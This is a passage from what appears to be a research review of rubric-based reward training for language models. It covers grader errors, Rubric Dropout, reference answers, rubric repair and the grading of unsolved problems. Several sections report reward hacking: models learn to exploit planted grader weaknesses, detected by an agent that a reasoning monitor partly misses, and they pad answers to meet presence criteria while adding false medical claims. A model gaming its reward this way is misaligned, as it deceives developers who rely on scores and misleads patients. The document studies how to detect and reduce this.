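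Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that searches training logs for the start of hacking, without access to the clean score. It detected hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of the starting step was off from the reference by 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor that read samples of the model's reasoning missed the hacking in three runs. Because the model learned to hack in every run, the test can't show how often the agent raises false alarms.

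The planted weaknesses are easier to study than natural ones, but cruder. A bonus of 0.5 for a stock phrase is large and consistent, while a real grader may credit a vague statement in one answer and reject it in the next. Wang and colleagues tested only one small model, with one planted feature per run.

### Hiding some of the criteria

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce how much a model gains from a grader's mistakes without replacing the grader. At each training step, their method hides a random share of every rubric's criteria and calculates the reward from the rest. It uses the same shortened rubric for all 16 answers to a question, because GRPO compares them with one another. At least three criteria remain, and testing uses the full rubric.

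If half the criteria are hidden, an answer whose entire 4-point lead comes from one criterion loses that lead half the time, while an answer that leads by 1 point on each of four criteria loses its whole lead only about one time in 16. The model is therefore rewarded less reliably for a trick that satisfies a single criterion than for an answer that is better in many respects. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, and their experiments don't establish that it is the mechanism.

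Qwen3 models of three sizes were trained on RubricHub's medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, then scored the models on HealthBench's difficult conversations and on ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions. The table gives average scores for steps 400 to 600 and the best score reached at any point in training without dropout.

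| Model and field | No dropout | About 30% hidden | About 50% hidden | Best point without dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 31.2 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 67.5 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 27.9 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | 63.2 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 19.8 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | 50.3 |

Dropout helped in 11 of the 12 comparisons and made no difference in the other. Yang and colleagues tried hiding 60% of the criteria only with the 8B model in medicine, where it did slightly worse than hiding none, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained.

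The gains in medicine may be due to chance. When Yang and colleagues repeated one of these runs, with half the criteria hidden, the 4B model scored 23.1 instead of 26.2, which is no better than training without dropout. The gains in science are mostly larger, but each comes from a single run.

In every row, the best checkpoint without dropout also scores higher than the late average with dropout. Choosing the best of about 30 checkpoints inflates the best scores a little, but not by the 10 points or more that separate the science scores. A developer who knows when to stop training therefore gains more from stopping then than from using dropout. Dropout is more useful when there is no reliable way to tell when to stop, or when training has to continue for other reasons.

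Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, which weakens dropout. If three criteria reward the same thing, hiding half the criteria at random removes all three only about one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried Block Dropout, which groups similarly worded criteria and hides each group together. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in their comparisons. The 2.8-point difference uses the repeated run that scored 23.1, and averaging both runs of each method reduces it to less than 1 point.

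Neither version corrects the grader. With half the criteria hidden, the 8B model's science score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 22 without dropout.

### Whether a reference answer would have prevented these errors

In the three kinds of error that Mahmoud and colleagues describe, the grader had the information it needed. The criterion on plasma and red cells states the whole claim, and the panel rejected the credit using the same criterion and answer. A reference answer would mostly have repeated the criterion. It could help more with criteria that leave out facts, such as HealthBench's deduction for invented clinical information.

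Graders with a reference answer give undeserved credit too. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi conclude that models that compare answers with a reference tend to accept answers they should reject. They also find that the frequency of errors matters less in training than whether the model being trained can learn to trigger them. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a study of mathematics problems with known answers, reports that model graders recognized 92% of correct answers in one collection, compared with 84% for rule-based graders, but that graders fine-tuned for higher accuracy became vulnerable to hacking during training. None of these studies measured exploitation rates for the same model with a rubric and with a reference answer, so they can't show which leads to more undeserved credit.

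A reference may work better if the grading model never sees it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, do this for questions about images. For a criterion with a definite value, a model only extracts the value from the answer, and an ordinary program compares it with the hidden reference. If the model could see the reference, it might copy the value from there even when the answer didn't contain it. Yu and colleagues report that this approach reduced undeserved credit without making scoring less accurate.

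In the bicarbonate example, a model would extract the recommended dose and a program would check whether it lies between 130 and 325 mEq. A dose of 780 mEq would fail, however persuasive the rest of the answer. The model can still extract the wrong number, because a good answer mentions both the full deficit of 780 mEq and the smaller first dose. A criterion such as "explains that the first correction is only partial" has no value to extract, so a model still has to judge whether the answer explains this.

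## Answers that meet the criteria and are worse

Even a perfect grader can't correct for a gap in the rubric, which is why an overdose outscored a safe dose in the bicarbonate example. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for the same problem across hundreds of questions, using the medical model they had trained with their strong grader.

### The same graders with and without the rubric

The three frontier models from the panel compared the trained and untrained models' answers to 500 medical questions. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. In the comparison without the rubric, they saw each pair of answers in both orders and rated the answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall.

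| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

All three graders gave the trained model a lower overall rating than the untrained one, by between 0.74 and 1.39 points. The majority vote produced a clear winner on 432 questions both with the rubric and without it. On 304 of these, the majority chose the trained model when using the rubric and the untrained model when not using it.

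Training with a more accurate grader reduced the damage. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 respectively. But even the best of these four models, trained on science with the strong grader, won only 37.6% of its comparisons against the untrained model when the graders had no rubric.

### How the score rises

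Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics cover what to include much more fully than what to avoid. They had a model classify all 12,956 criteria for the 500 questions. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. HealthBench, where physicians could deduct points, is less lopsided, with 76.1% for presence and 22.5% for absence. Rubric writers can list the facts, warnings and formatting that a good answer needs, but not every way an answer might mislead or go off topic.

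Training raised the weighted share of presence criteria that the model met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Practically all of the 13.5-point rise in the total therefore came from presence criteria. For criteria that require a safety warning, such as advice to consult a doctor, the share met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. These criteria carry only 8.4% of the weight but accounted for about a fifth of the total rise. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

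An answer can meet the criteria and still be worse, even when the grader makes no error. In an invented example, a user who has had a cold for three days asks whether to take antibiotics. The short answer is "No. A virus causes a cold, and antibiotics don't work on viruses. Most colds clear up within 7 to 10 days." The long answer contains the same sentences, then adds headings, remedies, possible complications and advice to consult a doctor before taking any medicine. It also falsely claims that green mucus means the infection has become bacterial and now needs antibiotics.

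| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that antibiotics don't work on the viruses that cause colds | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Lists at least three ways to relieve symptoms | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Says that most colds clear up within 7 to 10 days | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Names at least two possible complications | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Advises consulting a doctor before taking medicine | 3 | 0 | 3 |
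| Uses headings or lists | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Contains no false medical claims | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total, out of 22** | | **10** | **20** |

The long answer scores 91% and the short one 45%, although a user with green mucus who follows the long answer will ask for antibiotics. The only absence criterion has 9% of the weight, about the same share as in the rubrics of Mahmoud and colleagues. For the short answer to score higher, that criterion would need a weight of more than 12, over twice that of the central fact.

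A model can also learn one habit that earns points across questions. Yang, Guo and colleagues, who developed Rubric Dropout, point out that rubrics often repeat general criteria such as "well-organized". A model that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary meets that criterion wherever it appears, whatever the rest of the answer contains.

### What the comparison leaves open

Mahmoud and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis. When they followed the same questions through training, answers that met more presence criteria also tended to be longer (correlation 0.53), while meeting more absence criteria was not related to length. But they did not train a model on more balanced rubrics to see whether its answers stayed short, and they ran each setting only once.

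The graders without a rubric also had preferences, some of which came from their instructions. They had to rate five qualities, including conciseness and relevance, which both count against padding. They also had to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Other people might give completeness more weight. In *JudgmentBench*, for example, lawyers who compared documents without a rubric tended to choose the longer one.

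The scale for factual correctness also penalizes length, because it counts errors. One or two minor errors earn a 5, and three or four errors earn a 3. If 5% of a model's claims are false, an answer with 20 claims has one error, while an answer with 60 claims has three and gets a lower rating. Answers that met more presence criteria contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false showed no relationship with the number of criteria met. The fall in correctness may therefore come mostly from longer answers rather than a higher rate of false claims, though each additional false claim can still mislead a patient.

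Models wrote the training rubrics, but Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench questions, using rubrics written by physicians, and found a weaker version of the same pattern. Excluding ties, graders with the rubric preferred the trained model on 68% of questions, and graders without it preferred the untrained model on 57%. The overall rating given without a rubric fell by only 0.24 points. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effect to HealthBench's better balance of criteria, but that can't explain the smaller fall in this rating, because the trained model was the same and these graders never saw the criteria. A likelier reason is that the model's answers to these questions grew less with training, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters.

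Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence about human-written rubrics in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on rubrics that people had written for everyday questions, then compared its answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval. Training raised its win rate from 30.0% to 46.4%, but AlpacaEval's estimate of the win rate for answers of equal length went from 28.2% to 28.0%. On this test, the entire gain was therefore associated with longer answers.

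### What a reference answer would show

A reference answer shows how long a good reply is, which point comes first and what an expert chose to leave out. If a doctor had answered the question about antibiotics in three sentences, a grader could see that the long answer's list of complications was unnecessary. A rubric includes this information only if somebody writes a criterion for it. A model trained on the boric acid rubric would learn to write far more than the one-sentence reference answer.

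The grader still has to use this information. In their detailed prompt, Shi and colleagues told graders to mark down material that goes beyond the reference. Without such an instruction, a grader may treat the reference as a list of required contents, which brings back the problem with presence criteria. A padded reference would also teach the model to pad its answers. In *ARES*, a model trained against reference answers became poor at following explicit instructions, including instructions about length.

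Nobody seems to have repeated Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison using a model trained against reference answers, so it is unknown whether such a model would do better when graders have no rubric. Researchers have instead tried to fix the rubrics.

### More absence criteria

The obvious repair is to add criteria for what an answer should avoid and give them enough weight to matter. Mahmoud and colleagues propose this but don't test it. Gunjal and colleagues removed fault criteria without any loss, but many of those criteria were redundant, so the result is little evidence of whether the repair would work.

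A general absence criterion, such as "contains no false medical claims", applies to any question, but the grader has to supply the facts, as with HealthBench's deduction for invented clinical information. A specific one, such as "does not say that green mucus calls for antibiotics", includes the fact, but the expert has to predict the mistake. Either way, as Yang, Guo and colleagues note, somebody has to write the extra criteria.

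Rezaei and colleagues tested adding the same set of general requirements to every human-written rubric. The model's AlpacaEval win rate fell from 46.4% to 44.4%, but its length-controlled win rate rose from 28.0% to 30.3%, so it apparently depended a little less on length to win.

### Adding criteria during training

Instead of predicting mistakes, a developer can wait until the model makes them. Rezaei and colleagues start with a human-written rubric and extend it at each training step:

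1. The current model writes eight answers to a question. An earlier version of the model, either the untrained one or the one from the previous step, writes eight more.
2. OpenAI's o3-mini receives the existing rubric and one answer from each version. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria.
3. After all eight pairs, a model merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
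4. The grader scores the answers on the old and new criteria together, and training continues with that reward.

Comparing the current model's answer with an earlier one can reveal that the model has begun to pad its answers. One criterion found this way was "The response avoids over-specification and over-enumeration."

Rezaei and colleagues support the method with a mathematical bound. They assume that true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, some in the rubric and some missing from it. Then

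$$\lVert g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{rubric}} \rVert \;\le\; S \sum_{k\ \text{missing}} |w_k|$$

Here $g_{\text{true}}$ is the change to the model based on true quality, $g_{\text{rubric}}$ is the change based on the rubric score, and $S$ measures how sensitive the model's probabilities are to its parameters. The sum is the total weight of the missing criteria, so each one that o3-mini finds lowers the limit on the error, provided the criterion is genuine and o3-mini gives it the right weight. Sadler would also reject the assumption that quality is a sum of criteria.

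A new criterion can reward a false claim, as an example from the same paper shows. The question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers get full marks. One adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and the other adds an unnecessary remark about calcium carbonate in acid. Rezaei and colleagues treat the first addition as a strength the rubric should reward. But sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so the claim is false, and a criterion rewarding it would teach the model an error. An expert could catch such a mistake, and a good reference answer could reveal it, but o3-mini is told to base new criteria on the two answers and not on its own knowledge.

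The extended rubrics raised the AlpacaEval win rate to 54.0% or 55.0%, depending on which earlier version supplied the other answers. The length-controlled win rate rose to 31.5% or 30.4%, compared with 28.0% for the fixed human-written rubrics. Drawing new criteria from a single answer instead of a pair gave a win rate of 48.1%, or 29.4% with length control, so comparing two answers seems to help.

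### Rubrics that change with the model

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write long, cited reports, replacing old criteria with new ones along the way. Before training, GPT-4.1 reads search results for each question and writes initial criteria, which stay in use throughout training. At each step, GPT-4.1 reads the model's latest answers and the searches behind them, then writes positive criteria for strengths or facts that the rubric lacks and negative criteria for bad habits. For instance, if the model copies sentences word for word from its sources to raise its citation score, a new negative criterion can penalize the copying.

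To keep the rubric short, the method removes any added criterion on which all answers get the same score, then keeps only those of the remaining criteria whose scores vary most. Removing a criterion on which all answers score the same doesn't change the current GRPO update. But a successful penalty for copying would be removed as soon as no answer copied, and the model could then start copying again until GPT-4.1 detected it.

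Without the changing criteria, the average score on three benchmarks was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened during training. In a separate test of fixed rubrics, 500 steps of training on criteria written without a search lowered the HealthBench score from 37.5 to 34.8, while criteria written after a search gave 37.9. The documents found by searching thus supplied some of the knowledge that an expert or a reference answer otherwise would.

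The benchmarks in these tests use rubrics that people wrote or checked, so they could miss padding in the same way as the training rubrics. In their survey, Shan and Shao warn that updating a rubric together with the model risks feedback loops, in which the criteria drift from what their designers wanted.

### Separating the best answers from the merely good

Two answers can also tie because both meet every criterion. According to Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, errors in ranking the best answers do by far the most harm. Their argument starts by ordering the untrained model's answers by reward, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. If $q(u)$ is the true quality of the answers at position $u$, on the same scale, then the average quality after training is

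$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\, du}$$

The number $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the untrained model. When $\beta$ is small, the exponential gives nearly all the weight to answers with the highest rewards. With $\beta = 0.01$, a correct reward gives an average quality of 0.99. Reversing the order of the worse half of the answers leaves the average at 0.99, but reversing the better half lowers it to 0.51, barely above the untrained model's 0.50.

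The formula assumes that equally good answers get equal rewards. Padding breaks this assumption because it can raise an answer's reward without improving the answer. So although the theory explains why a rubric must separate good answers from excellent ones, it doesn't cover every kind of reward hacking.

Zhang and colleagues collect strong answers to each question and score them with the current rubric. GPT-4.1 compares the top two and adds or refines criteria to tell them apart, and the process repeats with the new rubric. In one example, two answers about a patient with serious symptoms tied, but only one called for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, so calling for urgent imaging became a criterion.

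They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the resulting rubrics. The table shows how often the trained model beat the stronger Qwen3-8B, as judged by GPT-4.1, and its scores on HealthBench and the finance part of *PRBench*.

| Training | Wins, health | HealthBench | Wins, finance | *PRBench* finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating two strong answers per question | 25.8% | 30.0 | 26.0% | 22.2 |
| Rubric written from the question alone | 21.7% | 30.0 | 37.2% | 26.9 |
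| Rubric refined with one pair of weaker answers | 22.4% | 29.1 | 39.1% | 26.9 |
| Rubric refined with one pair of strong answers | 26.5% | 31.6 | 42.2% | 28.4 |
| Rubric refined with four pairs of strong, varied answers | 34.4% | 35.1 | 49.6% | 30.2 |

The imitation run and the rubrics refined with one strong pair used the same number of answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Turning those answers into criteria worked better than imitating them on all four measures, though only slightly better in health. The answers play much the same role as reference answers, so this method improves rubrics by adding reference material. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and chose the winners, which may have inflated the win rates, but experts wrote the criteria in the two benchmarks.

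During longer training, models trained with the initial rubrics peaked early and then got worse. Refining the rubrics delayed this decline until late in training but did not prevent it. One possible reason is that the refinements did little to correct the shortage of absence criteria. Only 6.6% of them introduced penalties or prohibitions, and the criterion about imaging requires the answer to include another fact.

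### Attacking the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for gaps before any training takes place. A model first writes a rubric from the question, and their system, RubricArmor, then repeats the following steps:

1. An attacking model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but has a serious defect.
2. The grader checks that the answer really gets full marks, and another model confirms that the defect is present and makes the answer substantially worse.
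3. A repair model revises the rubric so that it covers the defect.
4. The grader checks that the bad answer now fails at least one criterion, and a reviewing model checks that the valid criteria have survived.

The process ends after seven rounds or after three in a row without a change. In one example, the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the only criterion in the rubric is that the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks, so the repaired rubric also includes a criterion for the location.

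The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which the better answer was known. Rubrics written directly from the question gave the better answer a higher score 70.1% of the time, with ties counting as half. RubricArmor raised this to 77.1%, and the method from *Chasing the Tail* reached 74.0%. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacking model described possible defects without writing an answer, and 72.8% when it wrote answers without deliberate defects. So the full gain required the model to write a deliberately bad answer that got full marks.

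The repairs mostly made criteria more precise. On one group of questions, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria. The small increase matters because every extra presence criterion is another reason to write a longer answer.

Models do all the checking, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a mistake about a defect can end up in the rubric. Their system also doesn't test whether a good, short answer keeps its points after a repair to the rubric. A developer with an expert's reference answer could easily run that test by scoring the reference with each new version of the rubric.

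### How much of the improvement is length

Two of these studies trained the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and tested it on AlpacaEval with and without length control. The table shows the gain over the untrained model in percentage points.

| Rubrics used in training | Study | Gain | Gain with length controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, fixed | Rezaei and colleagues | 16.4 | −0.2 |
| Human-written, plus general requirements | Rezaei and colleagues | 14.4 | 2.1 |
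| Human-written, plus criteria from comparisons with the untrained model | Rezaei and colleagues | 24.0 | 3.3 |
| Human-written, plus criteria from comparisons with the previous step | Rezaei and colleagues | 25.0 | 2.2 |
| Model-written from the question alone | Yang, Zhang and colleagues | 5.2 | 1.3 |
| Refined as in *Chasing the Tail* | Yang, Zhang and colleagues | 12.3 | 3.0 |
| Repaired with RubricArmor | Yang, Zhang and colleagues | 11.9 | 4.7 |

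The studies used different training questions, so rows from one can't be compared directly with rows from the other. Within each study, the repaired rubrics led to larger length-controlled gains than the original ones. But controlling for length removes most of each gain, even with the best repairs. The smaller figures in the last column could be due to chance, since a win rate near 30% on AlpacaEval's 805 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

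Length control discounts useful detail along with padding. Some of the longer answers may have deserved to win, and people who know the subject would have to read them to find out how many.

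## Tasks for which no expert can write the answer

Someone who knows the subject can often read a long answer and tell whether the extra detail deserves credit. The fifth premise requires experts to do something harder, which is to write criteria for answers they could not have written themselves.

A good answer is usually easier to recognize than to produce, so people who know what to check could write a rubric for a task before anyone has an answer. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 with a product of 8,051 takes some work, but checking 83 and 97 takes a single multiplication. A rubric for this task needs only one criterion, that the two numbers multiply to 8,051, and its author doesn't have to know either number.

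Factoring is an unusually favorable example, because every answer that meets the criterion is correct. Criteria for a medical reply or a research plan mostly describe features that a good answer must have but a bad one can also have. The argument also fails if experts can't recognize a good answer, or if they recognize it by qualities they can't state in advance, which was Sadler's objection to rubrics for essays.

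### Replies that physicians could not improve

OpenAI had physicians write replies to HealthBench conversations, either unaided or by editing a model's reply. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, the unaided replies scored lowest. Physicians could improve the replies of models from September 2024, but not those of GPT-4.1 and o3 in April 2025.

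The physicians' criteria still distinguished between models. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 32%, Gemini 2.5 scored 52%, Grok 3 scored 54% and o3 scored 60%. A physician who answers a patient in one sitting will leave out points that the same physician would include in a list of what a good reply contains. Criteria can therefore describe a more thorough reply than any the physicians wrote, while drawing only on what they already knew.

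The rubric also defines what counts as an improvement. OpenAI notes that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies, and HealthBench's emphasis on completeness favors long ones. A physician who cut a rambling reply down to what the patient needed might have lowered its score. If a model recommended a treatment better than any the physicians knew of, no criterion would reward it, and one might penalize it. HealthBench supports the fifth premise for answers that are more thorough than experts' own, but it can't show whether the premise holds when a model knows something the experts don't.

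### Criteria drawn from finished research

A task can also be too hard for the person who writes the criteria but already solved by someone else. PaperBench's criteria, for example, come from finished papers. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, used finished papers to train a model to write research plans. Carrying out each plan would be the best test, but it is slow and expensive, and in medicine it would be unethical to try out flawed plans on people. They instead built a rubric from each paper in four steps:

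1. Llama 4 Maverick reads the paper and picks out up to three insights that are new to it.
2. For each insight, it describes the problem the researchers faced beforehand and writes 15 criteria for a plan to solve it. The criteria must not demand specific results that nobody could have predicted.
3. It writes a reference plan with both the paper and the criteria in view.
4. Claude 4 Sonnet cuts the list to 10 criteria, scores the problem, the criteria and the reference plan, and keeps the best set for each paper.

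The model in training, Qwen3-30B-A3B, sees the problem but not the rubric. A frozen copy of the same model uses the rubric to grade its plans. For each criterion, the grader lists which of seven general guidelines the relevant part of the plan violates, for instance by being vague, overlooking a flaw or wasting money. The plan gets credit for that criterion only if the list is empty. Early runs produced much longer plans, so Goel and colleagues set a strict length limit on the plan, but not on the reasoning before it.

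Machine-learning experts spent 225 hours on the evaluation. They preferred the trained model's plan to the original model's for 70% of the research goals and approved 84% of the criteria. For medical papers and recent preprints in other fields, a panel of frontier models scored the trained models' plans 12 to 22% higher in relative terms.

The experts' preference is more convincing than the panel's grades, because the panel used the same kind of rubrics as the training. The preference contrasts with the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, in which graders without the rubric preferred the untrained model's medical answers. The length limit may explain part of the difference. However, the experts only expected the trained model's plans to lead to better outcomes, and the study did not carry out the plans.

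One of the research goals shows how much the criteria draw on the paper. The goal is to build a system that automatically improves the documentation of software tools so that language models can use the tools better. Five of the ten criteria repeat requirements from the goal. Of the other five, one requires the method to work with various language models, which an expert might have required without the paper. Another requires the system to decide when to stop revising by comparing consecutive versions of the documentation, which is presumably the paper's method. A plan to stop revising once performance on new tasks no longer improved would address the same problem but fail this criterion.

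Other tests of research judgment also take their standard from people who know how the work turned out. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can judge a method before anyone runs it, using 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions. Its labels are the soundness scores of reviewers who had the full submissions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models write proposals from the literature up to 2025 and measured how closely these matched papers published in 2026. The models kept up with researchers on broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches. Under this measure, a good idea that nobody pursued that year earns no credit.

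### Criteria that do not contain the solution

Any acceptable plan must meet the criterion about several language models, and an expert could write that criterion on the first day of a project. The criterion about consecutive versions is specific to one solution. Until someone has a solution, experts can write only the first kind of criterion, and a wrong answer can meet all of those.

| Criterion | Can an expert write it without a solution? | What an answer could still get wrong |
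|---|---|---|
| Gives the dose in mEq and uses the patient's weight | Yes | Recommends all 780 mEq at once |
| Is consistent from beginning to end | Yes | Builds every part on the same false assumption |
| Compares the new method with a control that differs in nothing else | Yes | Measures an outcome that doesn't matter |
| Gives evidence for each main claim | Yes | Leaves out contrary evidence or invents data |
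| Agrees with known results for simpler cases | Yes, if there are any | Breaks down in the new case |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | No | Omits the danger of overcorrection |
| Decides when to stop revising by comparing consecutive versions | No | Makes poor revisions before it stops |

The constraints in the first five rows are worth writing because they rule out many bad answers, but they rarely rule out all of them. The overdose in the bicarbonate example has the right units, uses the right weight and contains no arithmetic mistake. It can be caught only by checking it against a figure that somebody took from the reference answer or a drug label.

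Training makes this weakness more serious, because a model gets thousands of attempts to find answers that meet the constraints without being right. For example, it can report a control experiment that it never ran. PaperBench guards against this by rerunning experiments, which is possible only because they are computer programs.

Requiring an answer to agree with known results is particularly useful, because people can check that agreement even when the answer is unfamiliar. This suggests a way to grade a solution that nobody can check directly.

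### Judging a solution by what it helps to solve

Model graders with neither a marking scheme nor a reference solution tend to overrate weak proofs, so asking them to rate new research mathematics is risky. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, instead measure how much a proposed solution helps a model with related problems whose answers are known. The model receives the original problem, the proposed solution and one related problem. It tries each related problem many times, and the solution's score is the share of correct attempts:

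$$U(C) = \frac{1}{mT}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T} v_{jt}$$

Here $C$ is the proposed solution, $m$ is the number of related problems, and $T$ is the number of attempts at each. The value $v_{jt}$ is 1 if attempt $t$ at problem $j$ gives the correct answer and 0 otherwise. If a model gets 20 of 32 attempts right on one related problem and 12 of 32 on another, the solution scores 32/64, or 0.5.

One problem concerns a group of symmetries known as the Coxeter group of type D8. Solving it requires counting certain subsets of the group, called left cells, of which there are 11,504. One incorrect solution correctly reduces the problem to counting left cells, but then confuses their number with that of another kind of object and arrives at 170. This solution would still meet criteria about structure, consistency and the main idea. A related problem is the same question for the group of type E7,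 where the answer is known. A model that copies the flawed method will probably miscount there as well, and comparing its answer with the known one would reveal the error.

Son and colleagues tested the method on 70 problems written by university faculty. More than half were unsolved by any model they tried at the time. Each problem came with nine model-written solutions, four correct and five incorrect. As a baseline, the same models rated every solution directly from 1 to 10, 64 times each, so that both methods used about the same amount of compute. The table shows how often the top-ranked solution was correct, and how often a correct solution ranked above an incorrect one.

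| Model | Top solution correct, direct rating | Top solution correct, related problems | Correct above incorrect, direct rating | Correct above incorrect, related problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67.2% | 76.3% | 71.4% | 79.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 72.1% | 74.6% | 69.0% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 62.6% | 73.4% | 69.5% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 61.3% | 75.8% | 65.8% | 76.2% |

Choosing at random would give 44% in the first two columns of figures and 50% in the last two. With only 70 problems, a difference of a few points could be due to chance, but related problems did better in all eight comparisons. They also separated correct from incorrect solutions more widely on problems the model usually failed to solve. The baseline had no marking scheme, so the experiment doesn't compare the method with a rubric.

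The method doesn't require an answer to the original problem, but in this test the faculty members who wrote each problem had one. They also wrote up to two variants of each problem, choosing ones that become straightforward once someone understands the original, and received about $600 for each set of problems and solutions. For an unsolved problem, a mathematician would have to guess which solved problems require the same technique without knowing what that technique is.

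A solution's helpfulness on related problems can also differ from its correctness. A flawed proof may use a sound technique and fail only in a case that doesn't arise in those problems, while a correct proof may rely on a trick that works only on the original problem. The helpfulness score is therefore better for deciding which solution an expert should read first than for accepting one as proved.

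### When a computer can check every step

Some proofs can be accepted without an expert reading every line. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic spent a year studying whether the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite values in finite time ("blow up"), with help from the AI systems Claude and Codex. *anaguma's Shortform* (2024), a forum thread still active in 2026, reports that they released proofs for related problems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

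Lean can check a formal proof without a reference proof or a marking scheme. Mathematicians can write a statement before anyone knows how to prove it, and Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. As in the factoring example, one criterion is enough because no incorrect answer can meet it, provided the checking program works.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. A mistake in a definition could turn a hard theorem into a trivial one, and Lean would accept the trivial proof. Such mistakes are easy to rule out for a famous conjecture, but when a result depends on many new definitions, an expert has to read them. Lean also can't check whether a theorem was worth proving. A request for medical advice or a research plan has no formal statement, so its criteria have to rely on somebody's judgment of what is good.

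### Proposals that nobody has tried

Even recognizing a good research proposal can be hard. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well people and models judge proposals for AI safety research, whose value may depend on how future AI systems behave. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, and four of the ten scored the proposals for each question. The researchers then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them.

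Before the discussions, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Baig and colleagues found clear agreement only for preferences that a researcher was strongly confident in after a discussion. Those matched the preferences of researchers from the other pair 68% of the time. The benchmark uses only such preferences, and only where the two scores differ by at least two points. This leaves 92 pairs of proposals, on which Baig and colleagues estimate human accuracy at 77%. A more common measure, based on outside researchers who scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs.

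These figures are a problem for the argument's starting point, that experts recognize good work when they see it. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, so more time might have brought them closer together. But the transcripts of their discussions suggest that time would not resolve everything:

| Reason for disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about what will work or how future AI will behave | 23% |
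| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal should answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

A good rubric could prevent some of the 37% of disagreements that came from misreading, unfamiliar work, confusing text and unclear instructions. It could also set the weight of each criterion, but that would impose one researcher's priorities on the others without showing whose are right. It can't settle whether a technique will generalize when nobody knows. An expert can write "the method is likely to generalize" as a criterion, but each grader will judge that by their own expectations.

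Models did worse than the researchers. Anthropic's Fable 5 matched 60% of the labels, narrowly above chance. The other models scored as low as about 41%, and none did clearly better or worse than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

The comparison favors the researchers somewhat, because they had discussed the proposals with a colleague and the models had not. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which succeeded, so the comparison measures agreement with researchers. A model with better judgment than the researchers would lose points whenever it correctly disagreed with them.

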